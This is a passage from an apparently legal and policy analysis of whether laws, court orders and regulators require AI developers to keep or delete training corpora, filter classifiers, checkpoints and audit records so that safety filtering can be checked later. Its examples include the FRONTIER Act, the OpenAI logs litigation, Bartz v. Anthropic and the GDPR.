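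New York might be able to recover some of what it lost without passing another statute. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that the department may add reporting or publication requirements. If it required developers to submit the details of their tests, it would have its own copy and would not need to rely on theirs. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor, introduced a bill to add third-party verification. The legislation tracker Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as in committee.

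### Audit reports

Illinois's SB 315 is stronger than the California and New York laws in one respect: a developer must keep the unredacted report of its outside audit for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If a model is in use from 2027 to 2030, the developer must keep the report until 2035. In New York, the duty to retain information that was redacted at the model's release would end in 2032.

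An audit report is useful evidence about a filter if the auditor looked at it. The report might record the classifier's version, the threshold and the number of documents removed. A verifier could later compare these with the developer's own account, but couldn't test the classifier itself from the report alone.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to keep audit reports for the same period. That period lasts as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, which need not be the model that the auditor examined. Under a literal reading, a company that always has a frontier model deployed could never discard an audit report.

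The auditors may end up with very few records. The bill gives them access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require them to work on its premises. Their report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information they reviewed. If the developer later deletes the filter, that description could be the only remaining record of what the auditors examined.

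Under the bill, a developer that redacts part of a publication would have to send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, so that the government has its own copy. The bill is not entirely consistent, since another provision would give the same official only the redacted version of an audit report.

### Would "materials supporting the report" include datasets or checkpoints?

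The most important retention clause in the FRONTIER Act applies to very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they adequately control catastrophic risks. The organisation would report at least every six months. The organisation and the developer would both have to keep each unredacted report "and materials supporting the report" for at least five years after the assessment. The bill does not define these materials.

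There is a good case that the supporting materials include more than paperwork. The Under Secretary could at any time order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Suppose an organisation tests a pre-removal checkpoint and the released model in 2028, and concludes that unlearning removed most of the model's knowledge of virology. Nobody could reproduce that finding in 2030 without both versions. The organisation's report has to describe the materials it reviewed, including the checkpoint, which would naturally count as supporting material. On that reading, the government could ask for the checkpoint, because the bill gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the supporting materials on request.

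On the other hand, auditors usually understand supporting materials to mean their working papers, such as notes, test results and correspondence. The clause also applies to the verification organisation, and it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted a private contractor to store a copy of a frontier model for five years. The bill treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, and every extra copy makes theft easier. The drafters could also have named these artefacts in the clause, as they did in the part on state laws, which lists "model weights, training data, source code" among the things a state might make developers show to auditors.

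A court would probably read the phrase to cover test questions, answers, scores and logs. It might also include a filter classifier, which is a fairly small file, if the assessors ran it themselves. It could include or exclude a checkpoint, and it seems unlikely to include an entire corpus. On any reading, the clause covers only what the assessors relied on. If they accepted a written description of the filter, the description is the supporting material and the developer may delete the filter.

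The five-year retention period can also end while the Under Secretary can still order a repeat, because that power has no time limit. Each assessment starts a new period, so if the assessors rely on the same filter for every report, the file would have to be kept until five years after the last assessment. But the records behind a finding that the assessors never revisited would have to be kept for only five years. The Commerce Department could settle some of these questions in the regulations on assessments, which it would have to issue within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

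### Penalties, state laws and the bill's progress

As drafted, the bill's usual penalty does not apply to the clause on supporting materials. Most duties in the same section carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, but the list of subsections that trigger it omits the one on recordkeeping. The list includes the subsection just before the recordkeeping one, which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. A developer could hardly violate that subsection, so the omission may be a numbering mistake.

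The Attorney General might still obtain an injunction, but an injunction cannot bring back deleted files. A verification organisation faces a greater risk, because its licence can be revoked if it fails to meet its obligations. The duties to keep audit reports and redacted information are in a different section and do carry the $1 million penalty.

The bill has no equivalent of the EU's new power to order a company to keep particular files. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the provisions on these orders do not mention preserving evidence.

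If the bill passed, it would also prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. This could displace Illinois's rule on audit reports and the California and New York rules on redactions, but it is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt laws already in force. A state law that only required developers to keep corpora and checkpoints might fall outside all three areas, though developers would argue that its real purpose was to make audits possible.

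An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

Obernolte, a California Republican, took the contents of the FRONTIER Act from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill is some way from becoming law. The only action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the referral to two committees on 23 July. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena,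 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, the duty to keep supporting materials would take time to have any effect. Once the Commerce Department had licensed the first verification organisation with room for clients, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Models released in 2026 would have finished training long before any assessor arrived.

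### Laws on training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers filtering more directly than the frontier laws do. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data used to train any system released or substantially modified since January 2022. The summary must include, among other things, the data's sources, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. For example, a developer might say that it removed text on weapons biology to make misuse harder. But the law does not require the developer to disclose the filter's threshold or the amount of data removed, and it sets no period for keeping the data or the filter.

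xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law in December 2025. It argued that the summary would force it to give away trade secrets without compensation, that the state was compelling it to speak, and that the law was too vague. A federal district judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

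The outcome matters for any law that makes developers publish details of their filters. It matters less for a law that only requires retention, because a developer can keep a corpus on its own servers without disclosing it. The trade secret argument would become relevant again if a regulator asked to see the corpus, although a confidential inspection is easier to defend than publication.

AB 412, another California bill, is about copyright. The version that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training, and to answer rights holders who asked about their own works. This would have given developers a good reason to keep an index of the final corpus, because they could hardly comply without one. Such an index would be of limited use for checking a filter, because it does not list the documents the filter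 removed.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in the House in 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about their training data, including how they edited or filtered it. The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they suspect it used their work. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. A developer that had deleted its records could not comply, so the presumption would give developers a strong incentive to keep them. The presumption would not help with claims about filtering unless legislators extended it beyond copyright.

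Since October 2025, California's regulations on employment discrimination have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. A company that fine-tunes a hiring program on its past job applications therefore has to keep those applications. The rule would almost certainly not cover the training data of the underlying general-purpose model, but its wording could serve as a precedent for a broader duty.

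### South Korea, China and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide high-impact AI, such as systems for medical care, hiring or loan decisions, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and, where technically feasible, be able to give an overview of the training data. The decree that implements the Act requires them to keep documents showing which safety measures they took for five years, half as long as the EU period for high-risk systems. As in the EU, the duty covers documents and not the training data itself.

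A separate article of the Korean Act covers the largest systems, which the decree defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore has its own copy of the developers' claims, as the EU's AI Office does.

Chinese rules regulate the content of training data in more detail than its retention. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators require a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and its labelling rules, but set no retention period for the data.

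A Chinese technical document from 2024, TC260-003, gives detailed instructions for assessing the security of generative AI services. Providers need collection records for data they gathered themselves and contracts for data they bought. Reviewers must also read at least 4,000 random items from the corpus, and at least 96% of them must be free of the illegal or harmful content that the document lists.

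A corpus could pass this test with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would contain 40 million bad ones, so the test is far too lenient to detect a few thousand papers on enhancing viruses. It is better suited to more common material, such as politically forbidden, violent or discriminatory text. An inspector who doubted the result could repeat the sampling only if the provider had kept the corpus, because collection records list the sources of the text but not its contents.

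China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The country's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, set the same minimum for logs about users who asked for content without a visible label.

India has a similar rule in directions that CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued in April 2022. Companies must keep the logs of all their information and communications systems for 180 days. This wording might be broad enough to cover a log from a filtering run, but the developer could delete that log after the 180 days, often before releasing the model.

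## When do courts and investigators order AI records to be preserved?

Even when all of these laws allow a developer to delete a filter classifier, a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation can require the developer to keep it. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence comes mainly from judges' decisions. It starts when a company has notice that evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future one. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times, rely on this test in a motion for sanctions against OpenAI.

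The company then has to impose a litigation hold, which means suspending routine deletion of anything relevant. For example, if a developer's training software keeps only the latest few checkpoints, engineers may have to change that setting immediately. A company may not leave an automatic process running in order to destroy files it must preserve, according to *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*, the drafters' explanation of an earlier version of the federal rule on lost evidence.

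A legal hold covers only what is relevant to the dispute. If a novelist sues over pirated books, the developer has to keep the books, the records of where they came from, and probably the corpus that contained them, but it could still delete its biology classifier. The classifier would become relevant if somebody sued because a chatbot helped a poisoner, but an engineer may have replaced it three years before the lawsuit. The duty normally ends with the dispute, and a settlement may then require the company to destroy the files it had preserved.

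### Penalties for lost evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs penalties for losing electronic evidence but does not itself create a duty to keep it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* lists three conditions for these penalties: a company should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and further discovery cannot restore or replace what it lost.

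If a case meets all three conditions, the penalty depends on harm and intent. Another part of the rule, 37(b), applies when a company disobeys a court order.

| What the court finds | What the court may do |
| --- | --- |
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Take measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the company from using related evidence |
| The company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company |
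| The company disobeyed a discovery order | Treat disputed facts as established, bar evidence or arguments, and award legal costs |

A developer that suspended its deletion schedule but overlooked one classifier would probably face only the measures in the first row. In New York's federal courts, the other side must show that the developer more likely than not acted with intent, under a 2025 appeals decision that the News Plaintiffs cite.

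A retention statute would make the harsher penalties easier to obtain. *Rule 37(e) The New Law of Electronic Spoliation* explains that a court may infer intent if a company knew of a separate legal duty to keep a record, usually followed it, and then disregarded it. ("Spoliation" means losing or destroying evidence.) If the statute was meant to protect the person who later sues, the court may also conclude from a breach that the lawsuit was foreseeable, so the duty to preserve evidence had already begun. No such statute currently covers filters. A developer that deletes its classifier before anyone could foresee a dispute has usually broken no duty, and Rule 37(e) does not apply.

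### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles. The case depends partly on how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, and the best evidence is the logs of users' conversations. The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 about preserving the logs, but the news plaintiffs say OpenAI kept deleting them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", but only from that day on.

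OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order to preserve chats affected users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that keeping them indefinitely broke its privacy commitments to users. The order did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

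The order lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025 both sides agreed to end it as of 26 September (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI must keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the users are. OpenAI's general duties under Rule 37(e) did not change.

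Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Like a pre-removal checkpoint, they are useful because they show how the product behaved before the safeguard. According to the News Plaintiffs, the conversations survived without a court order because OpenAI's staff had collected them for an internal project on copied text.

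### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI for lost and withheld evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order. They also say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. The compressed files still exist, so OpenAI could argue that Rule 37(e) does not cover them.

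The most specific allegation concerns a sample of 20 million conversations that the two sides had chosen to represent the rest. OpenAI replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together these make up about 9% of the sample, though the motion puts it at 10%. Losing 9% at random would hardly affect an estimate, but the News Plaintiffs argue that the replacements left too few of the conversations that matter most to them, those in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. A verifier would have the same problem with an incomplete corpus, because even a random sample of what was left would miss any specialist journals that were gone.

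In the motion, the plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May 2025 order and then took no steps. This seems overstated, because in the agreement that ended the order, the same plaintiffs referred to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to it. OpenAI may have preserved most logs but deleted some that it should have kept. Much of the testimony on this point is redacted in the public version of the motion.

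The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, instruct the jury accordingly and make OpenAI pay their costs. In August OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI regards the disputed conduct as routine in a heavily litigated case. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, since OpenAI's list of developments in the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, contained no decision on the motion in late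 November 2026.

If the News Plaintiffs win, the jury may have to assume that the missing logs were unfavourable to OpenAI. Such an assumption can settle a lawsuit fairly, but would be little use to a regulator who needs to know which virology papers a filter missed.

The case also shows how hard it can be to examine a corpus that a company has kept. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It offered to let the plaintiffs search them on laptops in a room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs now say that OpenAI had already built search tools and used them to look for their articles. In November 2024 a change to one of the machines disrupted the plaintiffs' work. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI answers that the Times had requested the change, that it wiped only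 the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost.

### The deleted book datasets

The dispute over OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 datasets is largely about when the duty to preserve evidence began. Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025), a filing by the writers suing OpenAI, states that the company downloaded both datasets from LibGen, a pirate library, and consulted business staff, its own lawyers and outside litigation counsel before deleting them in 2022. The plaintiffs did not learn of this until March 2024.

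Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over training on books, but the duty to preserve records would already have applied if the company should have expected a lawsuit. The authors can argue that a company has little reason to consult litigation counsel about deleting files unless it expects a legal problem. But a careful company might ask its lawyers before deleting any large dataset. OpenAI gave "non-use" as a reason for the deletion.

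The lawyers' messages could show which account is right, but they are normally confidential. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, the authors suing OpenAI argued that it had given up that confidentiality by disclosing one of its reasons for the deletion. On 24 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She wrote that they were likely to be evidence of whether OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully. Wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work, so the deletion could be very expensive for OpenAI even if the company broke no duty to preserve evidence.

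Rule 37(e) may be of limited use to the authors, because it applies only to information that nobody can restore or replace, and OpenAI later recovered both datasets. They would have a better argument over the employee's original download, which OpenAI never found. In July 2026 the authors were planning a separate motion over the deleted book data, according to the News Plaintiffs. The Authors Guild (2026) reports that on 4 September the authors asked the court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

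A developer takes the least legal risk when it deletes old datasets or filters early, on a fixed schedule, before anyone has complained, but deleting them then also does the most damage to later checks.

### Midjourney's training data

A California case better shows how much a developer can keep and hand over. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney, whose models generate images and video, for copying their characters. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a protocol that both sides had agreed to, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The order covers handing over data and does not expressly require Midjourney to preserve any. It would still protect the data, because Midjourney could not delete the studios' copy.

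Midjourney must identify every storage location that holds the image and video datasets used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and confirm in writing that these locations hold all of the data. It must then copy everything to isolated cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy includes captions, metadata and any retained embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows. Midjourney must also supply an inventory and a declaration, signed by a named person under penalty of perjury, that it excluded nothing. The studios' lawyers can question that person under oath. The two sides split the costs of transfer and storage.

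The protocol is strong evidence that keeping whole training datasets is feasible. It covers five versions of the image model, the oldest from late 2022. Midjourney would have been reckless to agree to such a declaration if it had deleted the older data. Midjourney is also far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Text takes up much less space than images and video, so a language model's training data should be easier to copy.

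In some other cases, the developer has kept the only copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for instance, the authors' side had to view the datasets at Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025). This protects secrecy better, but the evidence survives only if the developer keeps storing it.

The protocol would be less useful for checking a filter. It covers data used in training, so it probably leaves out the images that Midjourney's filters removed. PayAuthors mentions neither the filters nor any checkpoints in its account. In a separate lawsuit, artists asked Midjourney to describe its training process in detail. They complain in *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025) that it gave only high-level descriptions of the filters it "typically applies". That does not establish which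 filter Midjourney used for which version. The declaration also does not prove that the files produced the released models. Proving that would require the kind of training transcript that Choi and colleagues proposed.

Another order in the Disney case requires hashing to prevent selective disclosure. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney When the Gen AI Output Is the Evidence* describes how Midjourney has to sample its users' prompts. It runs a keyword search, hashes the identifier of every prompt found, and hands over the 385 prompts with the lowest hashes. It also gives the studios a list of all the identifiers and hashes, without the prompts, so they can check that it picked the right 385. A sample of this size is large enough to estimate a proportion to within about five percentage points. Midjourney could still cheat by leaving prompts off the list, so a responsible employee has to certify in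 writing that the list is complete. A regulator could sample a corpus in the same way with very few resources.

### The European order on Grok

Regulators can sometimes act much faster than courts. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, to make sexualised images of women and children. On 8 January, the European Commission announced that X had to keep "all internal documents and data" about Grok for the rest of the year. According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, the Commission was extending an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates the earlier order to January 2025 and identifies the Digital Services Act as the legal basis of the new one.

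The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok when it issued the order, which The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes as preventive. The formal investigation followed on 26 January. The order still came after the harm was public, and it could not preserve anything that X had already deleted.

It is unclear whether the order covers Grok's training records. "All internal documents and data" is broad enough to include a corpus or a filter, and a filter for sexual images would be relevant. But the Digital Services Act regulates platforms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. If X's sister company xAI held the training files,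 it could argue that an order about the platform did not cover them. The order will expire on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it again.

### The Justice Department's memo

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how prosecutors should assess companies that use AI (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). Under the memo, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions and warnings people gave, the decisions they made, and what the AI system did. They should also ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If the company chose zero data retention, they should ask whether that was reasonable given the risks, and whether it kept other evidence.

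The memo influences companies because prosecutors consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. A company with poor records may find it harder to show that its programme works. The memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of recordkeeping, but unlike Rule 37(e), it gives companies a reason to keep records before any dispute begins.

The memo mainly covers how companies use AI, such as an agent that renegotiates a supplier's contract overnight. Prosecutors who suspected a developer of lying to investors about its biology filter could ask similar questions about the filtering run. Having no answer would not in itself be a crime, but deleting the records to obstruct a federal investigation would be, even if the investigation had not yet begun. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that chose its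 retention periods to comply with privacy law.

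## When does the law require training data to be deleted instead?

Laws on privacy, copyright and child abuse images can each require a developer to delete records that a verifier would need. US law makes it a crime to knowingly hold child sexual abuse images, and wanting to audit a filter is no defence. EU privacy law is more flexible and lets a company keep personal data for as long as it needs the data for a valid purpose. But no EU law expressly requires developers to keep a training corpus, so a developer who receives a deletion request usually cannot refuse by citing a legal duty to keep the data.

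### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person posted it publicly. A corpus taken from the web contains a lot of this personal information. Article 5 allows a company to keep personal information in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for the company's purposes, a principle called storage limitation. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed time limit.

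The case for deletion is strong once training has ended. Most people in the corpus don't know they are in it, and every further year of storage gives a thief or a curious employee another chance to read about them. An audit that may never happen is also a weak reason to keep the data, since almost any company could use it to justify keeping almost anything. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, wrote in 2019 that later finding data useful for making predictions does not retroactively justify keeping it (Wired-Gov, *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems*). A developer who first thinks of audits after training would face the same objection.

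Article 5 also supports keeping the data, because it requires companies to show that they followed the privacy principles. A developer that has deleted its corpus may struggle to show what it collected. A developer that wants to keep its corpus would be in a much better position if it had named auditing as a purpose before collecting the data, told the public, and set an end date for keeping it.

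According to the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), a developer may still need training data to retrain or evaluate a system, but should honour an erasure request if the model is finished and the developer no longer needs the data. In *Data minimisation*, an audit checklist, the ICO tells companies to document their reasons for keeping personal data. If a system cannot permanently delete the data, they should anonymise it or store it "out of reach" and restrict access.

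The French regulator, CNIL, is more explicit about audits. In *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management*, it recommends removing data that does not improve the model, but accepts that a developer may keep training data for longer to carry out audits or measure bias if general documentation of the data would not be enough. The developer should keep only the data it needs for this and secure it more strictly. General documentation is clearly not enough to audit a biology filter, because nobody can search a statistical summary for a virology paper. It is harder to show that the developer is keeping only what it needs. Checking the filter doesn't seem to require people's forum posts, but a verifier who wants to sample the corpus at random needs all of it.

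Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when a company no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. The exceptions offer little help to a developer who keeps a corpus voluntarily:

| Exception | Would it cover a corpus kept for audit? |
| --- | --- |
| A legal obligation to process the data | Only if EU or national law requires the developer to keep it. A retention order from the AI Office would probably count, but a US statute would not |
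| A task in the public interest | Possibly for a regulator or public archive that has this task by law, but probably not for a private developer |
| Scientific research or public archiving | Only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to show for one document |
| Legal claims | Yes for a current lawsuit, but this is a weak argument if nobody has made or threatened a claim |
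| Freedom of expression and information | Unlikely |

A new EU law requiring retention would bring the corpus under the first exception, but the Court of Justice could strike the law down if the duty were too broad. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for up to two years, because the directive interfered with privacy more than was necessary. A duty to keep every web page about every person for ten years would be open to the same challenge. Its defenders could answer that much of the text was already public and that only auditors would see the archive.

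### Is the model itself personal data?

Deleting the training data may not be enough, because models can memorise parts of it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR no longer applies to a model that meets this test. Otherwise, people can demand erasure from the model too, and Baker Botts' *CNIL published recommendations on application of GDPR to artificial intelligence* reports that CNIL expects developers to provide a way to do so.

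National regulators judge a claim that a model is anonymous case by case, starting with the developer's documentation. A developer that cannot support the claim may have broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the model leaks no personal data. Developers therefore have a reason to keep records of their tests, and to keep the training data until the tests are finished. A tester who gets a name and telephone number out of a model needs that data to tell whether the model memorised them or made them up.

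### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus has not yet changed any of these GDPR rules. Its amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but its amendments to the GDPR are in a separate proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it and the member states must still agree on a text.

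The Council's version would add an article to the GDPR confirming that developers may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use has been disputed. The new article would make collecting the data easier to defend, but the articles on storage limitation and erasure would still apply to keeping it for ten years.

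A change that the Council rejected could have mattered more for audits. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that, under the European Commission's original plan, data with identifying details replaced would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no means of re-identifying anyone. An outside archive might then have been able to hold a suitably altered corpus without being subject to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council instead wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing identifying details. The original plan might have helped little in practice, because removing every clue to a person's identity from billions of web pages is extremely hard.

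### Copies for research and copies for business

EU copyright law treats universities more favourably than companies when they want their results checked. The 2019 copyright directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790, has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of text or data to find information such as patterns and trends. Both allow people to copy works without permission if they have lawful access to them.

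Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive covers text and data mining by research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries. They must store their copies securely and may keep them for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results". A recital adds that EU countries may appoint trusted bodies to store such copies. Article 4 lets everyone else, including commercial developers, keep copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". Rights holders can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

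The difference in wording is a good reason to think that commercial developers are not allowed to keep copies just so that others can check their work. The legislators clearly considered verification, because they mentioned it in one article but left it out of the next. Courts also tend to read copyright exceptions narrowly. From an author's point of view, a company that has finished training has already benefited from the exception, and its copy of the author's novel is now only a risk.

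A developer could argue that the copies are still necessary for text and data mining, a permitted purpose. A verifier who runs a classifier over a corpus to find virology papers is analysing text automatically to find information, which fits the directive's definition. This argument is reasonable for an audit that is under way or on a fixed schedule, but weaker for one that might take place in eight years. It also depends on opt-outs, because a publisher that has opted out since the original crawl could object if an auditor needs a fresh copy of the corpus.

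Copying a corpus may be easier for a regulator. A 2001 EU directive lets member countries allow copying for public security and for the proper conduct of administrative or judicial proceedings. Where a country has adopted that exception, a regulator could copy a corpus for an official investigation without relying on the rules for text and data mining. But the exception doesn't require the developer to have kept anything.

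### Bartz v. Anthropic

The leading US decision on keeping training data depends largely on how the company got it. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The company planned to "store everything forever" and kept books even after deciding not to train on them. It also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw away the paper copies.

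Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission. He also allowed Anthropic to keep the scans, because each had replaced a printed copy it owned. But he did not accept that the plan to train some models excused a permanent library of pirated books. He doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it immediately used the copy for training and then discarded it.

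The ruling therefore does not oblige developers to delete lawfully acquired books after training, and it gives some help to those who want to keep an archive for audits. In a footnote, Alsup distinguished training from uses that inherently require a permanent copy, such as a service that checks essays for plagiarism. A developer could argue that verification is one of these uses, because nobody can check a deleted corpus. Alsup also compared Anthropic's library unfavourably with the Google Books project, whose partners had gone to great lengths to secure their copies. An encrypted archive open only to auditors would compare much better than a library that engineers could browse. However, a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the argument would almost certainly fail for pirated books.

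Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before any trial. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and all copies made from them, and to certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. It can keep the scans. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the court called the destruction a benefit to the authors. One author had also asked for the models to be deleted, but the court held that this went beyond the settlement.

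In the same agreement, Anthropic states that no part of either pirate library was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. Destroying the files will make this claim harder to check. If a verifier later finds one of the authors' novels in the corpus of a released model, the text could have come from the pirated file or from Anthropic's own scan of a printed copy. The verifier might be able to tell which by comparing scanning errors or formatting, but would need the original files. Hashes of the destroyed files would not match the training copies, because Anthropic removed page numbers and other text before training.

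According to the 2025 ruling, Anthropic had trained some language models on parts of the pirate libraries. Both statements can be true if it never sold those models. The clause also covers copies made from the pirated files, so the training data for those unreleased models will have gaps.

The court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, so the 30-day deadline for destroying the files was 19 August. The agreement exempts anything Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve, which may be a lot. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Anthropic probably has to keep at least the files relevant to those lawsuits until they end.

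A developer needs good records even to comply with a destruction clause, because it can delete every copy of a pirated book only if it knows which datasets contain it. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Andrews calls the case a warning to companies that do not properly track where their data came from.

### Illegal images

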